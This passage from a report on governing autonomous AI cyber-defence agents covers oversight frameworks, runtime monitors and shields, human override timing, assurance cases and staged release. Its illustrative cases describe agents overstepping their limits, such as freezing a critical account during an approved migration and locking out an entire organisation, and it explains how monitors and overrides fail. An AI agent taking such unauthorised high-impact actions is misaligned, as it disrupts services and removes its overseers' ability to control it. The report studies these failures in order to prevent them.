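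SecODD also requires two approvals for high-impact actions on accounts, customer-facing systems or shared policies, and it requires that the agent be unable to rewrite the log of its own decisions. By default, an audit passes if 95% of the required records are available. A department should probably specify some records that must never be missing, since the missing 5% could include the command that caused an outage.

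### A migration and a clock fault

Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two invented failures. In one, an agent limited to reversible actions detects mass file renaming, a typical sign of ransomware, on a critical application server. It isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account that the application runs under. But the renaming was part of an approved bulk migration, and the agent has interrupted a service that customers use.

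The researchers judge the action to be outside the envelope, because the declared envelope did not record the migration. The logs are complete, a supervisor could have intervened in time, and the rollback works, so the other three checks pass. The researchers attribute most of the fault to the organisation, which had not connected its maintenance calendar to the agent. The agent should drop to the advisory state when information about planned changes is missing, and it should need two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything.

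The verdict depends on hindsight, since a program checking the action at the time would have had no record of the migration and so no reason to block it on those grounds. Missing information is also hard to detect, because an empty calendar looks the same whether no migration is planned or someone forgot to enter one. The second indicator would add little if the migration also triggered it, as it would if the indicator were a sudden rise in disk writes.

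A simpler check on the agent's permissions would have prevented part of the damage. The researchers give freezing a critical program's account as an example of a high-impact action, so an agent limited to reversible actions should not have had permission to do it. Their example envelope would also have required two approvals to isolate a customer-facing service.

In the other failure, an agent has permission to revoke every login credential in the organisation. Staff log in with short codes that depend on the current time. Maintenance makes a clock drift, and correct codes begin to fail. The agent mistakes the failures for an attacker trying stolen credentials and locks everybody out. It alerts a person only after the lockout, so it fails the human oversight test as well as the envelope test.

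Here the researchers would remove organisation-wide revocation from the agent's normal authority and require both the security supervisor and the person responsible for accounts to approve it. During maintenance or a clock fault, the agent would only give advice or would halt. Staff could use narrower measures instead, such as slowing login attempts, blocking particular sources or asking users for extra proof of identity. The extra proof would fail for the same reason if it were another time-based code. The supervisor also needs an emergency account that the agent cannot revoke, because the lockout could otherwise prevent the supervisor from overriding the agent.

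After an incident, SecODD calculates how much responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the agent. In simpler notation,

$$L = \alpha\,[\text{outside the envelope}] + \beta\,(1-P_{\mathrm{int}}) + \gamma\,[\text{required safeguard failed}]$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and policymakers choose the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. With all the weights set to 1 and an intervention probability of 84%, the migration failure scores 1.16. In the lockout, where nobody could intervene before the action, the first two terms alone would give 2. The formula does not include the size of the outage, and the researchers intend the formula as a guide to the evidence, not as a way to calculate damages.

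Kang and colleagues state that these outcomes are illustrations, not measurements from a working security centre. Rollback passes in the migration case only because the scenario assumes that it works. The two cases show which records an investigator would need, but not whether organisations using SecODD have fewer or shorter outages.

### The NCSC's estimate of an action's risk

Someone must decide which actions are safe enough to include in the agent's envelope. *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, September 2026) offered a way to make that judgement. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, its author Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers get a clear signal when an exploit works, while defenders often get none and act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A patch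 meant to prevent disruption may cause it by disabling remote access.

Martin lists the method's five factors as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A commentator in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns* calls them scope, potency, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability, which appear to be the same five. The entries below are examples of how the factors might apply to three defensive actions, not the NCSC's ratings.

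| Factor | Block one connection from a laptop | Isolate the payroll server | Revoke every login credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One user | Everyone paid through it | The whole department |
| Impact | One program may stop working | Payroll stops | Most work stops |
| Criticality | Usually low | Very high near payday | Very high |
| Predictability | Good | Depends on hidden links to other systems | Poor |
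| Reversibility | Immediate | Quick to reconnect, but late payments have already done harm | Slow, since every user needs new credentials |

A department should not simply average the factors, because good results on four could hide a very bad one on the fifth, as with C-MADF's escalation score. The criticality of payroll also changes during the month, so a fixed rating for each action would be wrong on some days.

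The NCSC advises organisations to begin with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for an analyst. Chismon accepts that nobody has yet made autonomous defensive action safe enough to deploy. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the open question is how to prove deterministically that a "low risk" action really is low risk. Chismon gave two examples of research that might help. AI could analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route clients use to connect, or examine a program's code to establish every network call the program could make.

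Traffic logs alone cannot provide that proof, because they show only the routes that clients have used, and the proof has to cover routes they may need later. If a legitimate connection occurs on one day a year, a 90-day log has about a 75% chance of missing it. A full year's log would catch that connection, but not a link to a backup site that staff use only in an emergency.

Program analysis is more promising because it can cover behaviour that has never occurred, but precise results are hard to get. If a program reads an address from a settings file, the analysis may conclude that the program could contact any address. That conclusion is safe but doesn't help the department decide which connections to block. Even an exact list of network calls would not show how much harm blocking one would cause, so the department would still need to know which services depend on each connection. The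 NCSC promised a research agenda in September, and in October *Introducing a new AI chapter in the NCSC research problem book* (Paul J and Brad A, 2026) presented an addition to its list of research problems.

### Monitors that block actions

A written envelope has no effect until software enforces it. A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that checks each action the agent proposes and can block or replace it. Its main advantage is that engineers may be able to verify it even if they cannot verify the agent.

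*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers trust. The complex controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to the simple one before the system reaches a condition from which the simple controller could not recover. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a backup controller based on the proven control laws of the older 747.

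Shielding applies related reasoning to reinforcement learning. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, start with a precise safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. One of their examples is a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Software then calculates a safe set, $W$, in four steps:

1. Begin with every state that satisfies the rule.
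2. Remove any state in which every available action could lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
4. Allow an action only if all its possible results are in the set that remains.

In symbols, the shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ when

$$\mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W$$

where $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ contains every state that could follow. The shield can remove unsafe actions from the agent's list before it chooses, or it can let the agent choose and replace the action if it is unsafe.

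Suppose a payroll run starts at 18:00, the payroll server must stay online throughout, and reconnecting an isolated server takes up to 30 minutes. At 17:40 the agent mistakes a backup for data theft and proposes to isolate the server. The shield blocks the isolation because the server might not return until 18:10. Once the server is isolated, no later action can guarantee its return by 18:00, so that state is outside $W$. The shield instead temporarily blocks the backup's outgoing connection. A monitor that checked only the present state would have allowed the isolation, since the server is not needed at 17:40. The shield would have allowed it at 17:20, since the server would be back by 17:50.

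This protection works for any policy, including an untrained one, and it covers the year-end run even if that run never appeared in training. The shield needs the correct payroll time and a true upper limit on reconnection time, but it works without determining whether the traffic is theft. If reconnection can take 40 minutes, an isolation the shield allows at 17:25 could delay payroll until 18:05.

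The monitor can also share a fault with what it checks, as CrowdStrike's release checker did. If the agent and the shield use the same false calendar, both will be wrong. The shield's calculation also becomes difficult on large networks because the number of states multiplies with each machine. A department will usually have to build the shield for a small model of its critical services instead of the whole network.

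### When there is no safe state

Now suppose the attack on the payroll server is real. The attacker has root access at 17:40 and may copy the payment records at any moment. The department has two rules: payroll must run on time, and the records must stay secret. Isolating the server would delay payroll, but leaving it connected may expose the records. Blocking one outgoing connection may not help, since the attacker can open another. No action is certain to satisfy both rules, so the state is outside the safe set and there is no action the shield can allow.

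Simplex has the same problem, because it relies on a simple controller that can keep the system safe. A backup flight controller can keep an aircraft flying, and many machines can safely stop, but a compromised network may have no safe option. Isolating it stops the service, while doing nothing leaves it open to the attacker. The monitor can't reliably prevent this by switching to the simple controller earlier, because the attacker may have left the network with no safe option before anyone detected the intrusion.

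A department could configure the shield to choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. With the earlier figures of 8 for an outage and 10 for a successful attack, the shield would isolate the server on any suspicion, although isolation is worthwhile only above an 80% chance of compromise. An attacker who knew this rule could trigger an outage with one forged alert. Weighting the losses by probability prevents this, but it brings back the uncertain estimates that the shield was meant to avoid.

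The difficulty is smaller for rules that limit only the agent's own actions. The agent can always obey rules such as "never isolate more than 20 machines" and "never revoke the emergency accounts" by not acting. A monitor can therefore guarantee a limit on the number of machines the agent wrongly isolates, but not on the harm from an attack the agent fails to stop.

The other remedy is to create a safe state before an attack. A standby dispatch server on a separate network would let the agent isolate the main one without stopping the service. A payroll office might send its payment file to the bank a day early, so that payment no longer depends on the server that night. These measures cost money and need regular testing, and an attacker may reach the standby as well. They help more in the hardest cases than improving the shield's calculations, because they give the shield an option that avoids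 serious loss.

### What a person can do in time

When the software has no safe choice, a department might want a person to decide. Requiring approval before the agent acts can prevent it from wrongly isolating a system, while an override afterwards can only shorten the isolation. Neither helps much if the agent misses an attack, because there is then no action to approve or override. Staff need another source of alerts for those cases.

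The little published evidence on response times suggests that human decisions can take longer than an attack. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems observes that an alert can arrive in seconds while a decision to take a live system offline can take an hour. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* recounts a case described by Microsoft in November 2026, in which an attacking agent went from searching for exposed credentials to extracting cloud secrets in five minutes. A security team that met a five-minute target for acknowledging alerts could have begun investigating after the secrets were taken. Roth's figure is one expert's observation and the Microsoft case is a single incident, so neither gives a typical time.

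Approval delays are longest during a serious incident because analysts have more requests to answer. If an agent sends 40 requests at once, each takes the only analyst five minutes, and the deadline is 15 minutes, the analyst will answer three in time and 37 late, the last after more than three hours. If staff answered the year's other 1,010 requests on time, only 3.5% of the year's answers would be late. The department would then pass SecODD's default test, which requires 95% of overrides to meet the deadline, even though human oversight failed almost completely during the incident. Testing the override in a simulated crisis would expose this problem.

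Sending people fewer requests helps, provided the filter keeps the important ones. When the Government Cyber Coordination Centre searched for weaknesses in government code, it found that poor filtering passed the work on to security teams that were already stretched. For containment, a department could group 40 related isolations into one decision, although one mistaken approval would then affect all 40 machines.

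People also come to rely on automation that is usually right. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight with or without a reliable but imperfect computer aid. People with the aid did worse at the monitoring task than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The study used a simulated flight rather than a security centre, but an operator who has approved hundreds of correct isolations has the same reason to stop checking.

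The intervention probability can therefore overstate human control. SecODD requires the supervisor to understand the action and be able to stop it, but an acknowledgement log records only that someone responded. If a qualified person can intervene 84% of the time and recognises half of the wrongful isolations, the chance of a correct override is 42%. A department could measure recognition by planting mistaken proposals in an exercise and counting how many of them staff reject. It should include correct proposals too, since staff who rejected everything would otherwise score perfectly.

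Staff also need practice to remain able to stop the agent. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves operators with rare, difficult interventions while removing the routine work that would keep them skilled. Staff who have let an agent handle every intrusion for two years may struggle when they have to halt it.

### Authority granted in advance

Some argue that these delays mean it is no longer practical for a person to approve each action as it happens. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) call the mismatch between approval time and the time available to act a "governance latency gap". In their example, an electricity network may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent failures from spreading, while the approval procedure takes minutes or longer. Under this approach, people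 exercise their authority when they design the system and set its limits, and they use its records to review its decisions afterwards.

The argument is strong where harm develops within seconds, but the substation case is a deliberately simplified scenario. Yazdinejad and colleagues note that real electricity networks usually restrict automated responses to network-level measures and forbid changes to safety-critical components without human authorisation. Many government systems also have more time. During a five-minute intrusion, a trained operator may have time to make one decision prepared in advance, though not to discuss it at length.

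The usual reply is to grant authority in advance for actions that staff can reverse. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, recommends approved classes of low-risk, reversible actions, with a known owner for each asset and a tested rollback. Changes with broad or uncertain effects would still go to a person. Knack and Burke, in their CETaS work on autonomous cyber defence, likewise found that irreversible actions need explicit authorisation. In SecODD's terms, the agent would act alone in the reversible state, and a person would have to approve anything beyond it.

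This division often avoids the choice between speed and approval because the agent can contain a threat with a reversible action while a person decides whether to take an irreversible one. If ransomware is spreading from a file server, the agent can isolate the server at once and leave a person to decide whether to wipe it. Isolation stops the spread nearly as well as wiping would, and it preserves the data and the evidence. An agent with standing permission to wipe servers would gain little speed and could destroy the only copy of some data.

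People who approve an action in advance have time to think, but unlike those who approve it later, they don't know what else will be happening when the agent acts. If they approve isolating a server in March, the isolation may cut off a service that another department connected to it in June. The approval should lapse when the server's dependencies change, and the agent should only recommend isolation until someone renews it.

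Departments can also reduce how often anyone faces an urgent choice, through measures that do not require the agent to judge correctly within minutes. Roth recommends removing every exposed service, plug-in and long-lived credential that people do not need. Eurasia Review argues for enforcing access decisions where the data is stored, so that the system refuses an unauthorised request before anyone has identified an attack.

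The hard case is still a critical service whose isolation does immediate, irreversible harm, such as ambulance dispatch with no standby system. The isolation should not be classed as reversible just because staff can reconnect the server. An attacker may take control of dispatch while the agent waits for approval, but if the agent is approved in advance to isolate the server, a false alarm may stop emergency calls. The people responsible for the service have to decide beforehand which loss they would rather risk and how much certainty to require before the agent acts.

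## Building an assurance case for a cyber-defence agent

Before a department lets an agent act alone, someone has to judge whether the tests, explanations and limits are good enough for that use. An assurance case is a document that lets others check this judgement. It states a claim about the system, the context in which the claim holds, the evidence for it, the argument connecting the evidence to the claim, and the doubts that remain. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, note that standards and regulations already require safety cases in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control. Two NASA reports quoted in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommend them for increasingly autonomous aviation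 systems.

Suppose a department has rehearsed a rollback twenty times without a failure. A compliance checklist would record that the rollback had been rehearsed, and a test report would add the results and timings. In an assurance case, the department would also have to state which claim the rehearsals support, explain why rehearsals in quiet conditions are a fair guide to a real attack, and acknowledge that the failure rate could still be 14%. The Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* describes testing and evaluation as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence, and that evidence can be used in an assurance case.

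Kang and colleagues list seven conditions for showing that an organisation took due care, including a declared envelope, independent evaluation and prompt incident reports. The list is closer to a checklist than to an assurance case. A department that met all seven conditions would have good evidence of its diligence, but it would still need an argument about how likely a long outage still was.

Many industries draw their assurance cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, and the author divides it into smaller claims until each one is supported by a piece of evidence. Attached boxes give the context, assumptions and justifications. A black square marks a point where the reader needs a further argument, for instance that the list of hazards is complete.

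### AMLAS: the learned component

Researchers at the University of York developed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for building the safety case of a single machine-learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out six stages, given here with examples from cyber defence:

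1. Scoping: engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and decide what the component must do about them, such as never isolating a healthy payroll server.
2. Requirements: they turn this into something measurable, such as a maximum number of wrongful isolations per million host-days.
3. Data: they justify the training and test data as relevant, accurate, balanced and complete.
4. Learning: developers train and test the model and record their design choices.
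5. Verification: people independent of the developers check the model against the requirements, by testing and, where possible, by mathematical proof.
6. Deployment: engineers install the model, check that their earlier assumptions still hold, and plan how to monitor it.

At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in a ready-made argument pattern, and the completed patterns make up the safety case. After a failure at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one. They must get the system's safety requirements and acceptable level of risk from elsewhere, because AMLAS takes both as given.

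The original method mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. A reinforcement learning agent has no fixed set, because its own actions affect what it observes next. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the agent.

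In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal on at least 60% of trips, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on no more than 10% of trips.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random trips | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification team, 500 random trips | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
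| Verification team, 250 trips starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both random tests but failed to meet two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage. For a defence agent, the equivalent of the test near the obstacle would be a set of episodes that all begin during the year-end payroll run.

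The two passes are also weaker evidence than they seem. A result of 60.2% in 1,000 trips is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of 57%. The 20-step limit applies to every trip, but the tests compare it with an average, which can stay under 20 even when many trips take more. Following the stages did not prevent either problem, so an assurance case still needs a reviewer who checks the statistics.

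AMLAS leaves a large gap where an opponent adapts. In the delivery example, the obstacle is placed at random and stays put. Paterson and colleagues verify that a traffic-sign detector tolerates fog up to a certain density. Unlike fog, an attacker who fails once will try something else. A department could add a limit on exploitability at the second stage and a search for stronger attackers at the fifth. Any such search gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so the strongest supportable claim would be that several well-funded searches, on a stated date, found no attacker gain above the limit.

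### SACE: the agent in its setting

York's second method, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), covers the whole system. For a cyber-defence agent, this means the policy together with its permissions, its monitor, the network and the people on duty. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe eight stages:

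1. Define what the system may do on its own, the conditions in which it may do it, and the scenarios it will meet there.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios, each of which combines a situation with a decision, such as isolating an application server during a migration.
3. Write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to control those hazards.
4. Turn the concept into safety requirements for each part of the system.
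5. Justify the design against those requirements.
6. Find and manage any new hazards that the design creates, such as a monitor that blocks every action when its calendar fails.
7. Show that the system stays safe outside its intended conditions, which includes recognising that it has left them.
8. Verify the system.

The July 2026 edition mainly revises the eighth stage and its argument pattern. The rest is nearly the same as in the first edition, from 2022.

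The seventh stage is especially hard for a cyber-defence agent. In Kang's invented migration, the network left the envelope without any signal the agent could detect. The stage also requires a minimum-risk strategy for use outside the intended conditions, but a compromised network may have no low-risk option.

The first two stages depend on a good list of scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in an open setting such as a city street, so they want systems that can adapt safely to unplanned events. The missing scenarios on a street mostly arise by chance, but an attacker can study a cyber-defence agent and create one deliberately.

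SACE also covers only work done before deployment, so it excludes the repeated search for stronger attackers after release. It deals with one system at a time, so it does not cover a fault shared by copies of an agent in many departments. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023) proposes certifying agents individually and then in combination, which would partly address such faults.

### An illustrative fragment

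The service, tests and figures in this fragment of an assurance case are invented. A department takes benefit claims through a website that runs on six web servers and depends on a database and a shared sign-on system. The top claim is that the agent will not stop this service for more than ten minutes. No evidence can establish this with certainty, so the department sets a target of less than one such outage in a hundred years. The claim applies to a named version of the agent, with authority to isolate single machines, on the network as it stood on a stated date.

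| Sub-claim | Evidence | What rests on measurement | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope: the agent cannot disable the database, the sign-on system or the network equipment | Permission records; an attempt at every forbidden command on a copy of the network | Which commands the agent's account can carry out | Whether the list of things the website depends on is complete |
| Monitor: separate software blocks any isolation that would leave fewer than two web servers online | Tests of all 64 combinations of servers on and off; a load test | Whether the rule works, and whether two servers can carry the peak load | Whether the monitor will know which servers are working during an attack |
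| Rollback: if the website stops, software restores it within five minutes | 60 rehearsals, none late | A failure rate below 5% in rehearsals | Whether a real incident resembles a rehearsal |
| Override: if rollback fails, the person on duty restores the website by the tenth minute | 30 unannounced drills, 26 in time | A failure rate below 28% in drills | Whether staff would recognise the mistake during a real attack |

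The two failure rates are upper bounds at 95% confidence. To combine the sub-claims, let $s$ be the number of times a year that the agent stops the website despite the envelope and the monitor. The yearly number of outages longer than ten minutes is then

$$r = s \times P(\text{rollback fails}) \times P(\text{override fails}\mid \text{rollback fails})$$

Suppose the reviewers judge that $s$ is at most 0.5, or one stoppage every two years. If rollback and override fail independently, $r$ is at most 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.28 = 0.007, or one long outage in about 143 years, which meets the target. But if whatever defeats the rollback always defeats the override too, the last factor is 1 and the bound rises to one long outage in 40 years, which misses the target. Both could fail together if they use the same management network and an attacker has disabled it.

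The top claim therefore depends on staff being able to override the agent without the management network, which none of the four rows covers. The department should add this as a fifth sub-claim and repeat the drills with that network disconnected. It should also examine $s$ closely, because $s$ is a judgement and every other number is multiplied by it.

No row requires the neural network to choose well, because the department relies on permissions, a simple rule and rehearsed procedures instead. Hawkins and colleagues note in the AMLAS guidance that engineers can have less to prove about a learned component when conventional components back it up. For nuclear robots, *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends limiting safety claims to the autonomous parts and using proven technology.

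The top claim, as worded, has two weaknesses. An agent that never acts would satisfy it, so the full case needs a companion claim about stopping attacks. The two claims can conflict, because a rollback that quickly restores the website may also reconnect a compromised server. The top claim also permits any number of shorter outages. An attacker who provoked twenty outages of nine minutes each would keep the website down for a total of three hours without violating the claim. Adding a limit on total downtime per day would fix this.

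### How QinetiQ evaluates agents for UK defence

The ARCD programme separates the people who build agents from the people who evaluate them. According to QinetiQ, Frazer-Nash leads the track that supplies the agents, and QinetiQ leads the track that tests them. In October 2023, Frazer-Nash reported that the testing track had identified twenty research questions to answer before the programme's customer could evaluate such systems.

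By April 2025, QinetiQ had developed a six-phase test and evaluation process for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), though the company's public account does not name the phases. Evaluators work in cycles, gathering evidence to reduce uncertainty and updating their estimate of the main risks.

QinetiQ demonstrated the process on agents that other companies had trained in the PrimAITE simulator. The evaluators first measured how well users could do their work with no attack and no defender. They then measured the damage from attacks, how far the agent restored the network, and any harm it did when nobody was attacking. The first measurement lets evaluators separate the agent's effect from ordinary faults. If users complete 98% of their tasks on an undisturbed network and 95% when only the agent is present, the agent accounts for the three-point drop.

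The evaluators also tested how well the agents performed in different scenarios, then moved the best agent to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment. The move exposed differences in how the two environments were configured. QinetiQ concluded that more varied training could make future agents more robust.

QinetiQ was independent of the developers, but its track also supplies the environments in which the agents train. A mistaken assumption in one of these environments could affect both the training and the evaluation. Outside researchers can look for such mistakes in PrimAITE, which QinetiQ and Dstl have released as open source.

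Dstl does not appear to have published its own account of the process, and there seems to be no peer-reviewed one. The company's description includes no scores, and it lists acceptance frameworks, which would set the standards an agent has to meet, as work still to be done. The process can therefore supply evidence for an assurance case, but the programme has not yet decided how much evidence is enough.

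### Staged release

Some judgements in an assurance case concern the live network, so a department can test them only there. In a staged release, the department starts the agent with no authority and grants it authority gradually as evidence comes in.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence to collect before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Records the actions it would have taken on live data | Wrongful isolations proposed on machines confirmed healthy; proposals outside the envelope |
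| Advice only | Proposes actions for a person to approve | Wrong proposals, including those that staff rejected; results of approved actions |
| Reversible actions | Acts alone where staff can undo the action in time | Outages caused; rollback and override times; results of attacks by a hired team |
| Wider authority | Takes some high-impact actions that people approved in advance | Independent review, repeated for each new type of action |

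The last three stages correspond to the advisory, reversible and high-impact states in Kang's framework. The framework also requires a risk assessment for reversible actions and independent validation for high-impact ones. The seven due-care conditions include evidence from shadow mode and hired attackers, but all seven are compulsory only for high-impact actions. A department should ask for that evidence earlier, because an agent can wrongly isolate a server as soon as it acts alone.

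Setting the thresholds for moving between stages is a separate problem. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues listed setting thresholds for authorising such agents as one way to guide the field. The thresholds for laptops will differ from those for a dispatch server.

Shadow mode cannot show the effects of the agent's proposals, because the network responds only to the actions people take. Suppose the agent proposes isolating a file server at 02:10, but the analyst blocks one connection instead, and at 02:30 the attacker reaches a second server. The log records only what followed the block. Isolation might have ended the intrusion, driven the attacker elsewhere, or stopped a service that nobody knew depended on the file server. In symbols, if the agent proposes action $a$ in state $s$ and staff instead take action $b$, the log contains an outcome drawn from $P(s'\mid s,b)$ and no information about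 $P(s'\mid s,a)$.

The problem grows as an incident continues. If the agent and the staff have a 95% chance of agreeing on each decision, independently of the others, they will agree on all twenty decisions in an incident only 36% of the time. In the other 64%, the agent's later proposals respond to a situation that its own actions would have changed. Attackers also have no reason to adapt to an agent that never acts, so shadow mode gives no evidence about whether they could exploit the agent.

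Testers can fill part of this gap by recreating the incident on a cyber range and following the agent's choices from the first disagreement onwards. The department can also carry out a few of the agent's proposals where mistakes would do little harm, such as on spare laptops, and compare the results with the simulator's predictions.

During the advice stage, the department can see the real effects of the agent's proposals, but staff reject many of the mistaken ones before they are carried out. Suppose the agent proposes 100 isolations, five are wrong, and staff reject four of those five. The live record then contains one mistake in 96 isolations, although an unsupervised agent would have made five in 100. The department has to count the rejected proposals too, or the agent will seem about five times safer than it is.

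### Objections and replies

Critics can object that an assurance case is written to persuade. Both York methods use a definition that requires the case to be "compelling". Whoever writes it usually wants the system approved and can choose tests that make it look good, whereas a checklist at least fixes the questions in advance.

Independent challenge is the main remedy. In the delivery-vehicle example, the verification team's plan revealed a weakness that the developers' random tests had missed. However, one research group devised the whole example, so it is better evidence for targeted tests than for separate teams. A department can also require the author to record the evidence against each claim. In the benefits fragment, this would include the four failed drills and any past outage with an unlisted cause. If a long case contains no contrary evidence, a reviewer has good reason to ask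 how thoroughly anyone searched for it.

A tidy diagram with many measurements can make the top claim seem more certain than it is. If the reviewers are 95% sure of each of the four judgements in the fragment, and the judgements are independent, they should be only 81% sure that all four are right. The rollback may make up for an error about the envelope, unless both fail for the same reason.

A test report relies on the same uncertain judgements as an assurance case, but the assurance case lists them so that reviewers can challenge them. It is less clear whether this leads to fewer failures. Paterson and colleagues cite applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace as some evidence that AMLAS is usable, and say that they are still evaluating its effectiveness.

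An assurance case also goes out of date when the model or the network changes. Each change invalidates only some of the evidence, which makes the case easier to maintain. Retraining the agent invalidates its shadow-mode results and the search for stronger attackers, but not the tests of its permissions. Moving the benefits website to a new supplier invalidates the list of dependencies and the rollback rehearsals. If most of the duty staff leave, the override drills have to be repeated. A department can attach a version and date to each piece of evidence so that software can flag what is no longer valid after a change.

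Paterson and colleagues recommend two kinds of monitoring after release. Online monitoring compares the component's performance with its requirements while it runs. Offline monitoring checks for changes in the operating environment that make the requirements wrong. Deployment of one system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed that the software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed. Paterson and colleagues say that how to keep evidence valid throughout a system's life is an open question. Keeping it valid is harder for a cyber-defence agent, because attackers can learn from their encounters with the agent.

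### Published cases

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete assurance case for an autonomous cyber-defence agent. The closest examples come from other fields and cover systems that were not built to face an opponent who studies them. Paterson and colleagues cite a full application of AMLAS to a wildfire-alert system. Imrie and colleagues cite a complete safety case for the reinforcement learning component of a small self-driving car, although its developers applied only three stages of AMLAS, and did so after they had built the component.

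A full assurance case for an agent on a government network may need to stay secret, because it would list the actions the agent cannot take, its known weaknesses and the arrangements for overriding it, all of which would help an attacker. A department could show the full case to a security-cleared reviewer and publish only the claims and the verdict, but outside researchers could not then check the argument.

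## What governments ask for before an agent may act

A department that has written an assurance case still needs to know what its government expects the case to show. By November 2026, governments had published three kinds of document on the subject: plans, which describe what a government hopes to build; guidance, which a department does not have to follow; and binding rules. Most of what they had published about autonomous cyber defence was plans or guidance, and they had written the binding rules mainly with other kinds of AI in mind.

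### The UK's Cyber Shield

Britain has the most ambitious plan. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, given on 22 April, Jarvis (2026) promised AI defences that would autonomously find and fix weaknesses in the country's most critical networks. He invited AI companies to develop them with the government because he did not think off-the-shelf products would be enough. In May the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, confirmed that it had a blueprint. According to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*, GCHQ plans to have the system running within five years, covering energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services.

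The NCSC published more detail on 7 July. It envisages "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against attacks in real time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense* lists six functions that the system will need:

1. Reliable and explainable AI that organisations can use with confidence on live systems, at scale.
2. Federated agents, which run national operations under the control of individual organisations and communicate securely with one another.
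3. Agents that find and mitigate vulnerabilities on a scale people could not manage.
4. Real-time sharing of information between organisations, so that agents can detect and contain intruders.
5. Automated scanning of critical UK internet addresses for exposed weaknesses.
6. Automated national responses, such as blocking domains known to be malicious.

Scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing does not, as The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports. The NCSC accepts that some of the functions need significant research progress first.

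Reliability and explanation are the first requirements. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, users must be confident that the agents can make "safe, reliable and significant real-time changes". The agents would work within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators. "Significant" changes go well beyond quarantining one laptop. The published descriptions don't give an acceptable rate of wrong changes or specify what an explanation must contain.

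They also leave open who decides when those authorities disagree. Suppose a national operation blocks a domain that a hospital's appointment system depends on, and the hospital's own limits forbid the block. Either the hospital can refuse, which leaves a gap in the national response, or it has lost control of what happens on its network.

Sharing information and responding nationally would spread mistakes as well as protection. If one agent mistakes a software supplier's domain for an attacker's, an automatic national block cuts all the supplier's customers off from it at once, a shared failure like the CrowdStrike outage. A staged block would limit the damage. If it reached only 2 of 100 departments in the first ten minutes, staff there might notice the mistake before it affected the other 98. However, the delay would also give a real attacker ten more minutes in those 98.

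The NCSC's Annual Review, published on 3 November, is the latest account of the programme. *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, describes a five-year programme in which the NCSC provides the core platform and data and industry builds the defensive tools. (techUK names the culture department as the NCSC's partner, whereas the July accounts name the science department.) Dividing the work this way complicates assurance because a fault in the platform could affect every tool built on it. No public document appears to assign responsibility for assuring a tool and the platform together.

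The July plan set out a sequence of testing, iterating and scaling, but no timetable. Five years from the spring announcements would be 2031. The NCSC expects states to be able to use AI in their cyber operations by 2028, and thinks AI-powered malware will probably feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure. If both forecasts hold, departments will face such attacks for about three years before the Shield is due.

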